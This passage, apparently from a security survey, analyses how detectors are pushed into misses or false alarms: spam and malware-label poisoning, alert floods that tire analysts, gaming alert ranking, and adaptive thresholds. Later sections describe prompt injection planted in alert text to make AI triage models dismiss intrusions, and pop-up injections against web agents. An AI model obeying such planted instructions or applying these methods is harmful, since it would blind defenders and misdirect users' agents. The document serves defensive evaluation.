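2. From the rest, draw three pairs of random samples. Each pair has 100 messages for training and 100 "quiz" messages with known labels.
3. For each pair, train one filter on the training messages alone and another on the same messages plus the new one.
4. Compare how many legitimate and how many spam quiz messages the two filters get right, and average the changes over the three pairs.
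5. Do the same for each calibration message, to find out how much an ordinary message changes the results.
6. Reject the new message if it lowers either success rate by much more than an ordinary message does. The cut-off is three standard deviations below the median change.

The test is sensitive because its training samples are small. One message added to 100 has about the same weight as ten added to 1,000, so a single dictionary message affects the small filter roughly as much as the whole attack would affect the real one.

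RONI rejected every dictionary message, whichever word list the message used. The harm each message did was more than five standard deviations from the median. The filter then marked 95% of legitimate mail correctly, the same as with RONI and no attack.

The defence was much less effective against focused attacks. It rejected only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. The attack messages again made up 1% of the training data:

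| Share of the target's words guessed | Targets marked as spam, without RONI | Targets marked as spam, with RONI | Targets marked as legitimate, with RONI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 2.7% | 79% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 36% |
| 50% | 23% | 20% | 19% |
| 90% | 79% | 62% | 20% |
| 100% | 86% | 66% | 21% |

Barreno and colleagues attribute the difference to the quiz messages. A dictionary message raises the scores of words that occur everywhere, so the damage shows up in almost any set of quiz messages. A focused message affects the filter's verdict on one future message, and the quiz probably contains nothing like it. An attacker who guesses more words causes more incidental damage to other mail, so RONI catches more of the well-informed attacks. But those attacks also work best, and most of them still succeed.

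A defender could add examples of important mail to the quiz, such as past bids or orders from large customers. This would probably catch some focused attacks, but only those against mail whose importance the defender had foreseen.

Even without an attack, RONI rejected 2.8% of ordinary legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam, and the share of legitimate mail marked correctly fell from 97% to 95%. The share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%, apparently because training on some ordinary messages harms the filter more than it helps. RONI may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, because they differ from known spam and may resemble legitimate mail. An intrusion detector with the same defence would then learn about new intrusions later.

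RONI also made training about a hundred times slower. On the example network, testing all 100,000 daily connections with three pairs of samples would take at least 300,000 training runs a day. A defender concerned only about planted hostile examples could test just the connections labelled hostile. If those were the 109 that raise alerts, testing them would take about 330 runs a day.

The procedure also offers little protection if the attacker has already got into the set of messages that the defender trusts, because it uses that set to evaluate new messages. And because it tests messages one at a time, it would miss an attack in which each message does slight harm but hundreds together do a great deal.

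### Poisoned labels for Android malware

Defenders often label training data for malware detectors using VirusTotal, a website where anyone can submit a file to be scanned by more than 70 commercial antivirus engines. They commonly count a program as malicious if enough engines flag it. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) showed in *Trust Under Siege* how an attacker could use this practice to make detectors flag harmless Android apps.

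The attacker adds a small, inactive piece of known malware to a harmless app and submits the app to VirusTotal. Many engines rely on signatures, so they flag the app even though its behavior hasn't changed. In the experiments, an average of about 20 engines flagged each altered app. Earlier research found that false detections are much rarer when more than five engines flag an app, but a training set that requires five or ten detections would still include the altered apps as malware.

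Barreno and colleagues' attackers had to send examples that were hostile in some sense. Here the engines correctly recognise a piece of malware in an app that is harmless as a whole. Planted signatures make antivirus software delete a victim's files, whereas these apps cause harm later, when somebody trains a new detector on the labels, and the harm is to apps that nobody has altered.

The attack works because the new detector and the antivirus engines examine different parts of an app. Lan and colleagues tested three published methods for turning an app into features. Drebin uses permissions, function calls and network addresses, MaMaDroid uses the order of function calls, and MalScan uses the network of calls between functions. All three ignore the part of the app where the researchers put the malware, so the detector receives exactly the features of a harmless app with the label "malicious".

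The researchers collected 20,329 malicious apps from 196 malware families and 20,769 harmless ones from 50 categories of the Google Play store, and used about 40,000 of them in their main experiments. They tested a broad attack and a targeted one:

| Attack | Share of training data poisoned | Apps in a set of 40,000 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1% | 400 | Detector performance fell by 15% at low false positive rates |
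| Targeted | 0.015% | 6 | The detector flagged one chosen harmless app |

If the defender keeps the false positive rate low, poisoned labels should mainly make the detector miss malware rather than raise false alarms. The correlated outlier attack creates the same tradeoff between false positives and false negatives in Polygraph.

For the targeted attack, the researchers made clones of the chosen app, varied them slightly so that their features surrounded those of the original, and got the engines to flag them. A detector trained on the clones then flags the original but remains about as accurate overall. In some configurations, five clones were enough. A company could use this attack against a competitor's app, and Lan and colleagues suggest that a government could use it to suppress software under the pretext of national security.

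The percentages refer to the training set, but an attacker normally controls only what goes into the larger collection the defender draws it from. If a defender picked 40,000 apps at random from a collection of 4 million, the attacker would need to place about 600 clones in the collection to get six into the training set, and about 40,000 altered apps for the broad attack. The targeted attack still looks feasible at that scale, but the broad one would be hard to hide. The researchers also trained the detectors themselves, so the results don't show how a commercial product would respond.

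Removing the poisoned apps is difficult. Lan and colleagues report that the targeted attack evaded methods that look for anomalies in training data, and that existing defences against similar poisoning could reduce a detector's performance too much for practical use. A defender could scan each app for inactive pieces of known malware, but the researchers chose file types that are common in harmless apps to make such filtering laborious. Running each app to check for harmful behaviour would give a better label but take far more resources. A defender who can't run every app in the training set could run only those labelled malicious that closely resemble well-known harmless apps, since the targeted attack depends on such clones.

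## How one error leads to the other, and what defences trade away

An intruder can use false alarms to get a break-in past a detector without disguising it. Enough false alarms can lead a company to turn the detector off, raise its threshold or leave alerts unread, and the break-in may then succeed. These responses differ in how many false alarms are needed to provoke them and how long they leave the company exposed.

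### Turning the detector off

Barreno and colleagues imagined an administrator who disables the whole detector, but an intruder who plans ahead needs only one rule disabled. Moran (2026), in *Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models*, cites a survey reporting that overloaded analysts often ignore alerts, disable rules or pass alerts to colleagues.

Suppose a rule for detecting password guessing normally raises three alerts a day. An attacker triggers another 50 a day with harmless traffic that resembles password guessing. The analysts find that every one of these extra alerts is false, and after two weeks they switch the rule off. The attacker can then guess passwords without triggering the rule, and can stop sending the harmless traffic, because the rule stays off until someone remembers to restore it. It is hard for the attacker to know when the rule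 has been switched off, unless it also blocks traffic, in which case the harmless traffic starts getting through.

### Raising the threshold

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses, so an attacker can cause misses by giving the defender a reason to raise it.

The example network normally produces 109 alerts a day, 9 of them true, and its analysts can read 120. If an attacker adds 500 false alarms, the total rises to 609, and a manager might raise the threshold until only 120 remain.

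How many intrusions a higher threshold misses depends on how the added alarms score. If they barely reach the old threshold, raising it slightly removes them and few true alerts. But if they closely copy a known intrusion, they score as high as the true alerts. Suppose the 100 ordinary false alarms score lower than both groups. Raising the threshold removes those 100 first, then has to remove 389 of the remaining 509 alerts, which have similar scores. About two of the nine true alerts would survive, so the detector would catch 21% of intrusions instead of 90%.

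The manager may also leave the threshold there after the attacker stops. The queue is short again, and the manager can't tell from it which intrusions now score too low to appear.

### Leaving the true alert unread

If the company changes nothing, the detector still flags nine of the ten intrusions, but the analysts may not get to them. Let *d* be the share of intrusions that the detector flags, *A* the usual number of alerts, *m* the number of added false alarms and *K* the number of alerts that analysts can read. If they choose at random and there are more alerts than they can read, the share of intrusions that the detector flags and an analyst reads is:

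Effective detection = *d* × *K* / (*A* + *m*)

| False alarms added | Alerts in total | Share that analysts read | Effective detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 100% | 90% |
| 11 | 120 | 100% | 90% |
| 131 | 240 | 50% | 45% |
| 500 | 609 | 20% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1,109 | 11% | 10% |

The first 11 false alarms only use up the analysts' spare time. After that, each one displaces another alert, and 131 are enough to halve effective detection. In 2001, the tool Stick could raise three times that many in two seconds.

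A flood of false alarms hides a short intrusion better than a long one. With 500 false alarms added, an intrusion that raises a single alert has an 80% chance of going unread. If it raises ten alerts, the chance that nobody reads any of them falls to 11%. The attacker would need to add about 5,300 false alarms to bring that chance back to 80%.

The calculation also assumes that analysts discard unread alerts at the end of each day. If they keep them, one day's flood leaves a backlog of 489 alerts, which takes more than six weeks to clear because analysts have time for only 11 extra alerts a day. Someone eventually reads the true alert, but if analysts read in order of arrival, each new alert would at first wait about four days, long enough for an intruder to do a lot.

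### Ranking and grouping the alerts

Many security teams probably sort alerts by severity, according to Uetz and colleagues. Sorting can defeat a flood of false alarms if they rank below the true alerts, because analysts then read the true alerts first.

An attacker who knows that analysts always read the most severe alerts first can fill their day with 120 false alarms of higher severity than the planned intrusion, so that nobody reads the alert for the intrusion itself. If analysts read alerts in random order, the same 120 false alarms would still leave effective detection at 47%.

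Moran's ranking formula makes it possible to see how an attacker could work on both alerts at once. It gives each alert the priority

*R* = *c* + *κ* × *σ* × log₁₀(*h*)

where *c* is the severity of the suspected attack on a scale from 0 to 10, *σ* is the uncertainty about that severity, *h* is the detector's confidence between 0 and 1, and *κ* sets how heavily the organisation penalises uncertain alerts. The logarithm is negative, so low confidence lowers the priority.

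Suppose *κ* = 1 and an intrusion has a severity of 9 and an uncertainty of 1.8. At a confidence of 0.9, its priority is 8.9. If a partial disguise lowers the confidence to 0.1, the priority falls to 7.2. A false alarm with a severity of 7.5, an uncertainty of 1.5 and a confidence of 0.95 has a priority of 7.5, so it now ranks above the intrusion. The intrusion still raises an alert, but when the queue is long enough, ranking below the false alarms has the same effect as raising no alert.

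In Moran's tests on two public datasets, this ranking performed better than simpler ones when the detector's output was randomly degraded, scoring 0.9963 against 0.8215 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Random degradation is a weaker test than an attack in which an intruder lowers the confidence of one chosen alert.

The risk-based ranking that Uetz and colleagues tested uses more cues, and an attacker can influence several of them. An alert's score rises with the number of other alerts about the same machine, so false alarms aimed at an unimportant machine would move its alerts up the ranking. Rare types of alert score higher than common ones, so an intruder could make a type common before the real attack triggers it. But false alarms about the real target would draw attention to it, so the intruder has to aim them at other machines. Uetz and colleagues measured their 92% success rate with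 nobody trying to manipulate the ranking.

Grouping related alerts works better against crude floods. If all 500 false alarms come from one address and the software shows them as a single item, the analysts have 110 items to read and finish them before the end of the day. The attacker can get around this by using many addresses. If the software groups by type of alert instead, the addresses don't matter, but a true alert of the same type is grouped with the false ones. An analyst who samples ten of the 501 alerts and closes the rest has about a 2% chance of seeing the true one.

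### Choosing what to inspect when the intruder knows the policy

If analysts read alerts in a predictable order, an intruder can work out which ones nobody reads. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) treats the choice of order as a game. The defender assigns a probability to each possible order of alert types. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not the order drawn on a given day, and picks the attack with the highest expected gain. The attack fails if analysts reach one of its alerts before their time runs out.

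Suppose a detector raises about 120 alerts a day of each of two types, X and Y, so the analysts can read only one type. An intrusion costs the company $50,000 if it raises an X alert that nobody reads, and $150,000 if the unread alert is a Y. The attacker gains whatever the company loses.

| How often analysts read Y first | The intruder's best choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Y | $150,000 |
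| Half the time | Y | $75,000 |
| Three-quarters of the time | X or Y | $37,500 |
| Always | X | $50,000 |

Under the best policy, defenders read the more dangerous type of alert more often but not always, so that neither choice is better for the intruder. Laszka and colleagues proved that finding this policy is computationally hard in general. A faster approximate method came close to the best policy in their tests, which included alerts from a hospital's patient record system. They suggest reading alerts of the same type in random order, because otherwise an intruder could time an attack so that its alert lands at the end of the queue.

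*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) extends the game over many rounds and uses reinforcement learning to find each side's policy. The attacker sees every waiting alert and knows the defender's policy and past inspections, but cannot predict the next random draw. The method repeatedly trains each side to respond to the other's current mix of policies, then adds the new responses to the mix.

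They tested the learned policy with the signature detector Suricata on recorded traffic. The recording came from only ten desktop computers, so they multiplied the false alerts by 100 to resemble a larger network, which gave about 92,000 every half hour. In one comparison, analysts could inspect 1,000 alerts in that time. Measured by the defender's expected loss, the learned policy did 50% better than spreading inspections evenly over the alert types. The even spread did significantly better than Suricata's built-in priorities, because the intruder could choose attacks whose alerts Suricata ranked last. Misjudging the attacker's resources made the learned policy only about 5% worse.

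In both models, the false alarms come from normal activity and the attacker chooses only the intrusions. An attacker who can also cause false alarms is more dangerous than these results suggest. In Tong and colleagues' data, one web attack raised six alerts of a type that normally produced about 1,600 false alarms every half hour. Analysts who used all 1,000 of their inspections on that type would almost certainly find at least one of the six. If the attacker added 16,000 false alarms of the same type, the analysts' chance of finding one would fall to about 30%.

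Under the policy, analysts always inspect three of the ten alert types, because harmless traffic never triggered them in the recording, and divide their remaining time among the other seven. If such an attacker found a harmless way to trigger one of the three, they could also use up the analysts' time before the analysts reached any other alerts.

### Whether intruders have done this

Attackers can raise alarms on demand, and overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alert. Ndichu and colleagues write that sophisticated adversaries could exploit the resulting blind spots, but this judgement does not establish that anyone has done so.

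It is uncertain how often intruders use false alarms as cover, partly because a case is hard to prove. An investigator would have to show that the same person caused both the false alarms and the intrusion, and that the analysts overlooked the intrusion because of the alarms. The false alarms should be on record, but the example network already has 100 a day that nobody caused on purpose. An attacker who needs 131 more could spread them over several types and sources, and an investigator might take them for an unusually high number of accidental ones. Experiments with recorded traffic cannot show how often intruders do this.

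### When a model reads the alerts

A defender can have software screen every alert and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Ndichu and colleagues describe machine learning models that recognise patterns in past false alarms, and language models that summarise incidents and help analysts investigate. Such software does not get tired and can handle far more than 120 alerts a day.

Suppose a triage model passes 95% of true alerts to the analysts and dismisses 90% of false ones:

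| Situation | Alerts that reach analysts | Effective detection |
|---|---|---|
| No model, ordinary day | 109 | 90% |
| No model, 500 false alarms added | 609 | 18% |
| Model, ordinary day | 19 | 86% |
| Model, 500 false alarms added | 69 | 86% |
| Model, 500 added that it passes 90% of the time | 469 | 22% |

The model slightly reduces detection on an ordinary day because it dismisses some true alerts that analysts would have read. In return, it makes a crude flood almost useless, since the attacker would need more than 1,000 ordinary false alarms, instead of 11, to use up the analysts' time. But this protection depends on the model recognising the false alarms. As the last row shows, an attacker who learns which false alarms the model passes to analysts can fill the queue again.

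The same attacker could instead cause the opposite error by getting a true alert dismissed. Analysts would then never see it, however much time they had. This might be easier than fooling the detector, since the model usually works from a short summary of an event, while the detector has already measured the traffic.

Language models add another weakness, because alerts often contain text that outsiders wrote, such as a web address or a user name. An attacker can put instructions for the model in that text, which researchers call prompt injection. The instructions could make the model dismiss a real intrusion or escalate hundreds of harmless events. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that evaluations of such systems measure resistance to prompt injection, how often the system invents facts, and how much time it saves. They also found persistent gaps in the field's work on attacks of any kind.

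An attacker can also manipulate the training of a triage model that learns from analysts' past decisions, without needing any wrong labels. The attacker causes hundreds of false alarms of one type, the analysts correctly close them, and the model learns to dismiss that type. This has the same effect as tiring analysts until they disable a rule, but without anyone deciding to disable it.

### Scores that added content cannot lower

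Many evasion attacks add harmless material to malicious input. A defender can rule these out with a monotone classifier, whose suspicion score never falls when someone adds content. A simple version adds points for suspicious features and never subtracts any.

This protection makes the detector less accurate even without an attacker, because the detector can no longer use evidence that a program is harmless. Suppose a detector flags programs that score 4 or more. An ordinary installer scores 5 for changing system settings but loses 3 points for containing text typical of a well-known publisher, so it passes with a score of 2. An intruder can copy the same text into a hostile program to lower its score by 3 points. A monotone detector doesn't subtract points for such text, so it catches the hostile program but also flags the installer. The defender can raise the threshold to let the installer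 through, but then other hostile programs pass too.

An attacker who wants false alarms can still add content to raise the score. For example, a merchant can plant attack-like text in a competitor's product reviews. A monotone detector makes a false alarm more likely, because the harmless material on the page cannot offset the planted text.

The guarantee covers only additions, so an intruder can still lower the score by removing or re-encoding the suspicious part. The guarantee also suits some features poorly. Debicha and colleagues disguised floods by making short connections slightly longer. A detector that can never treat a longer connection as less suspicious would stop this, but it could no longer use unusually short connections as a sign of scanning.

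### Thresholds that follow the traffic

A fixed threshold produces too many alerts on busy days and too few on quiet ones, so some defenders adjust it. The simplest method sets the threshold each day to produce as many alerts as the analysts can read. An attacker who adds 500 convincing false alarms then causes the same drop as in the earlier example, from 90% to 21%, without needing to persuade a manager to raise the threshold. But the threshold comes down again when the false alarms stop.

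More elaborate systems move the whole boundary between normal and abnormal. *IDSMorph* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that learns from live, unlabelled traffic what is normal for each service on a network. It groups similar connections, treats the centre of the largest group as normal, and flags connections too far from it. It does this in four ways, comparing connections and clients both within one service and across several.

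The detector uses earlier centres to smooth out brief changes. If a statistical test shows that the centres have been drifting, the detector adopts the latest one without smoothing. This lets it follow lasting changes in legitimate traffic, but an attacker who keeps up a gradual change for long enough may make it follow that change too.

Fu and colleagues ran the detector for a month in a research organisation while hired attackers chose their own methods and timing. It reportedly caught every attack, and 99.99% of its alerts were true. At most about 11,000 of the 2.27 billion traffic records (less than 0.0005%) were hostile, so that precision would mean roughly one false alarm in the month. This is far better than Axelsson thought necessary. The result depends on knowing which traffic was harmless, and the researchers acknowledge that their attack records do not prove this for the remaining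 traffic.

The design protects more strongly against misses than against deliberate false alarms. It flags a connection if any of the four comparisons looks abnormal, so an intruder has to appear normal in all of them, while someone who wants false alarms needs to distort only one. Suppose a rarely used service gets 40 similar visits in the period the detector examines, and an attacker sends 60 nearly identical visits of a different kind. If the detector treats them all as visits to the same service, the attacker's visits form the largest group and the 40 legitimate ones look abnormal. The researchers assume that an attacker controls fewer than half of the devices, but a single device can make more than half of the connections to a quiet service.

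In their tests, three kinds of disguise reduced the detector's performance by less than 2 points out of 100, but they concede that harmless behaviour must dominate the traffic and that sustained poisoning remains a limitation.

### Exemption lists

Defenders often stop repeated false alarms by telling the detector to ignore their source. Analysts then get no alerts about that source, so this is riskier than exempting it only from automatic blocking, which would still let analysts receive alerts.

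An exemption can still be worthwhile. Suppose a backup server causes 40 of the example network's 100 daily false alarms. At $10 per alert, exempting it saves $400 a day. A missed intrusion costs $50,000, so the exemption saves money overall if it causes the detector to miss fewer than one intrusion every 125 days. The saving would be larger if the analysts were short of time, because they could read other alerts instead.

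This estimate is based on past intrusions, when nobody had a special reason to choose the backup server. Once the server is exempt, any intruder who learns of the exemption has a reason to choose it. An attacker may also be able to forge false alarms from a machine until tired analysts exempt it, then break into that machine or continue to forge its address.

A narrower exemption limits the damage. The company could ignore large transfers from the backup server to its usual storage machine between midnight and 4 a.m., and still receive alerts about anything else the server does. An intruder would have to meet all of those conditions to exploit the exemption, but the false alarms would return whenever the backup ran late. Giving each exemption an expiry date helps prevent forgotten ones from staying in place, though someone then has to decide again whether the alarms were innocent.

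### Retraining on the attack

When a detector misses a new attack, the obvious remedy is to train it on examples of that attack. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured both what improved and what got worse after such training. They studied web agents, not network intrusions, but their detector also has to tell hostile input from harmless input that resembles it.

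A web agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on websites, such as finding the cheapest hotel. In these attacks, a page shows the agent a pop-up with an ordinary-looking request to sign in, prove it is human or allow notifications, but the button leads to a page or file that the attacker controls. The researchers combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes to make 180 attack pages for each of two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents get only a picture of the screen, while browser-use agents also get a list of the page's buttons and links.

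A detector called WARD-2B barely helped against these pages. The attacker succeeded in 91.5% of runs against the computer-use agent and 87.0% against the browser-use agent. The researchers then trained the detector further on their attack pages. To measure false alarms, they replaced the instructions in the same pop-ups with legitimate notices and removed the harmful links. They also tried harmless pop-ups from another collection, VPI-Bench:

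| Measurement | Agent | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | Computer-use | 91.5% | 0% |
| Successful attacks | Browser-use | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups | Computer-use | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| False alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups | Browser-use | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| False alarms on VPI-Bench pop-ups | Computer-use | 0% | 45.6% |
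| False alarms on VPI-Bench pop-ups | Browser-use | 0% | 42.1% |

The retrained detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general, because it also flagged many from a collection it had not trained on. If one pop-up in 1,000 were hostile, the detector for browser-use agents would stop that one and about 766 harmless ones. Training on both harmless and hostile pop-ups might reduce the false alarms but could also bring back some of the misses.

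An attacker could use these false alarms too. An alarm ends the agent's task, and the researchers assume that an attacker can show a pop-up through an advertisement. The merchant could therefore buy an advertisement with a harmless pop-up on a competitor's site, and many customers' agents would stop before buying anything.

The fall to zero is also weak evidence of how well the retrained detector would stop an attacker who adapts, because the detector faced only the fixed attack pages. With another detector, SnapGuard, attacks using the fixed pages succeeded 15.9% of the time against the browser-use agent and 24.3% against the computer-use agent. When the researchers let a language model rewrite each pop-up using SnapGuard's responses, with at most ten attempts per page, the success rates rose to 80.6% and 78.3%. Nearly all of SnapGuard's earlier alarms had come from a check on the page's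 visual complexity, which has little to do with whether a button is dangerous.

### What a fair test must report

A test of a defence should measure the miss rate under attacks meant to cause misses, and the false alarm rate under attacks meant to cause false alarms. It should also measure both rates on ordinary traffic, to show how much the defence increases errors when nobody is trying to fool the detector. All four figures must come from the same detector at the same threshold. Otherwise a researcher could report few misses at a low threshold and few false alarms at a high one, although no defender could have both at once.

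A test should give the two attackers different powers, because the one who wants false alarms usually can't rewrite a customer's connection but can use other means, such as look-alikes and planted content. Hossain and Moriano's test on the vehicle network allowed both attackers the same small changes to the same features. Such a test measures both errors but may understate how easily an outsider could cause one of them. A test should also assume that each attacker knows about the defence, and state how many attempts each one gets.

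The choice of harmless examples matters as much as the choice of attacks when testing a detector. Zhang and colleagues also tried their original set of detectors on clean pages and pages with an ordinary cookie banner, and none raised an alarm in 60 runs per agent. DeAction, a separate guard that checks each of the agent's actions against the user's task, interrupted 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent. Clean pages can expose a defence that flags almost everything, but a detector that has learned to flag pop-ups might still pass that test. The harmless set therefore has to include input that closely resembles the attack.

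Error rates also don't measure what happens after an alert. If people review the alerts, a test should state how many they can read and in what order they read them, then report how many true alerts they reach while an attacker is adding false ones. If the detector blocks traffic automatically, the test should count the legitimate users who lose access, including those whose traffic the detector never scored.
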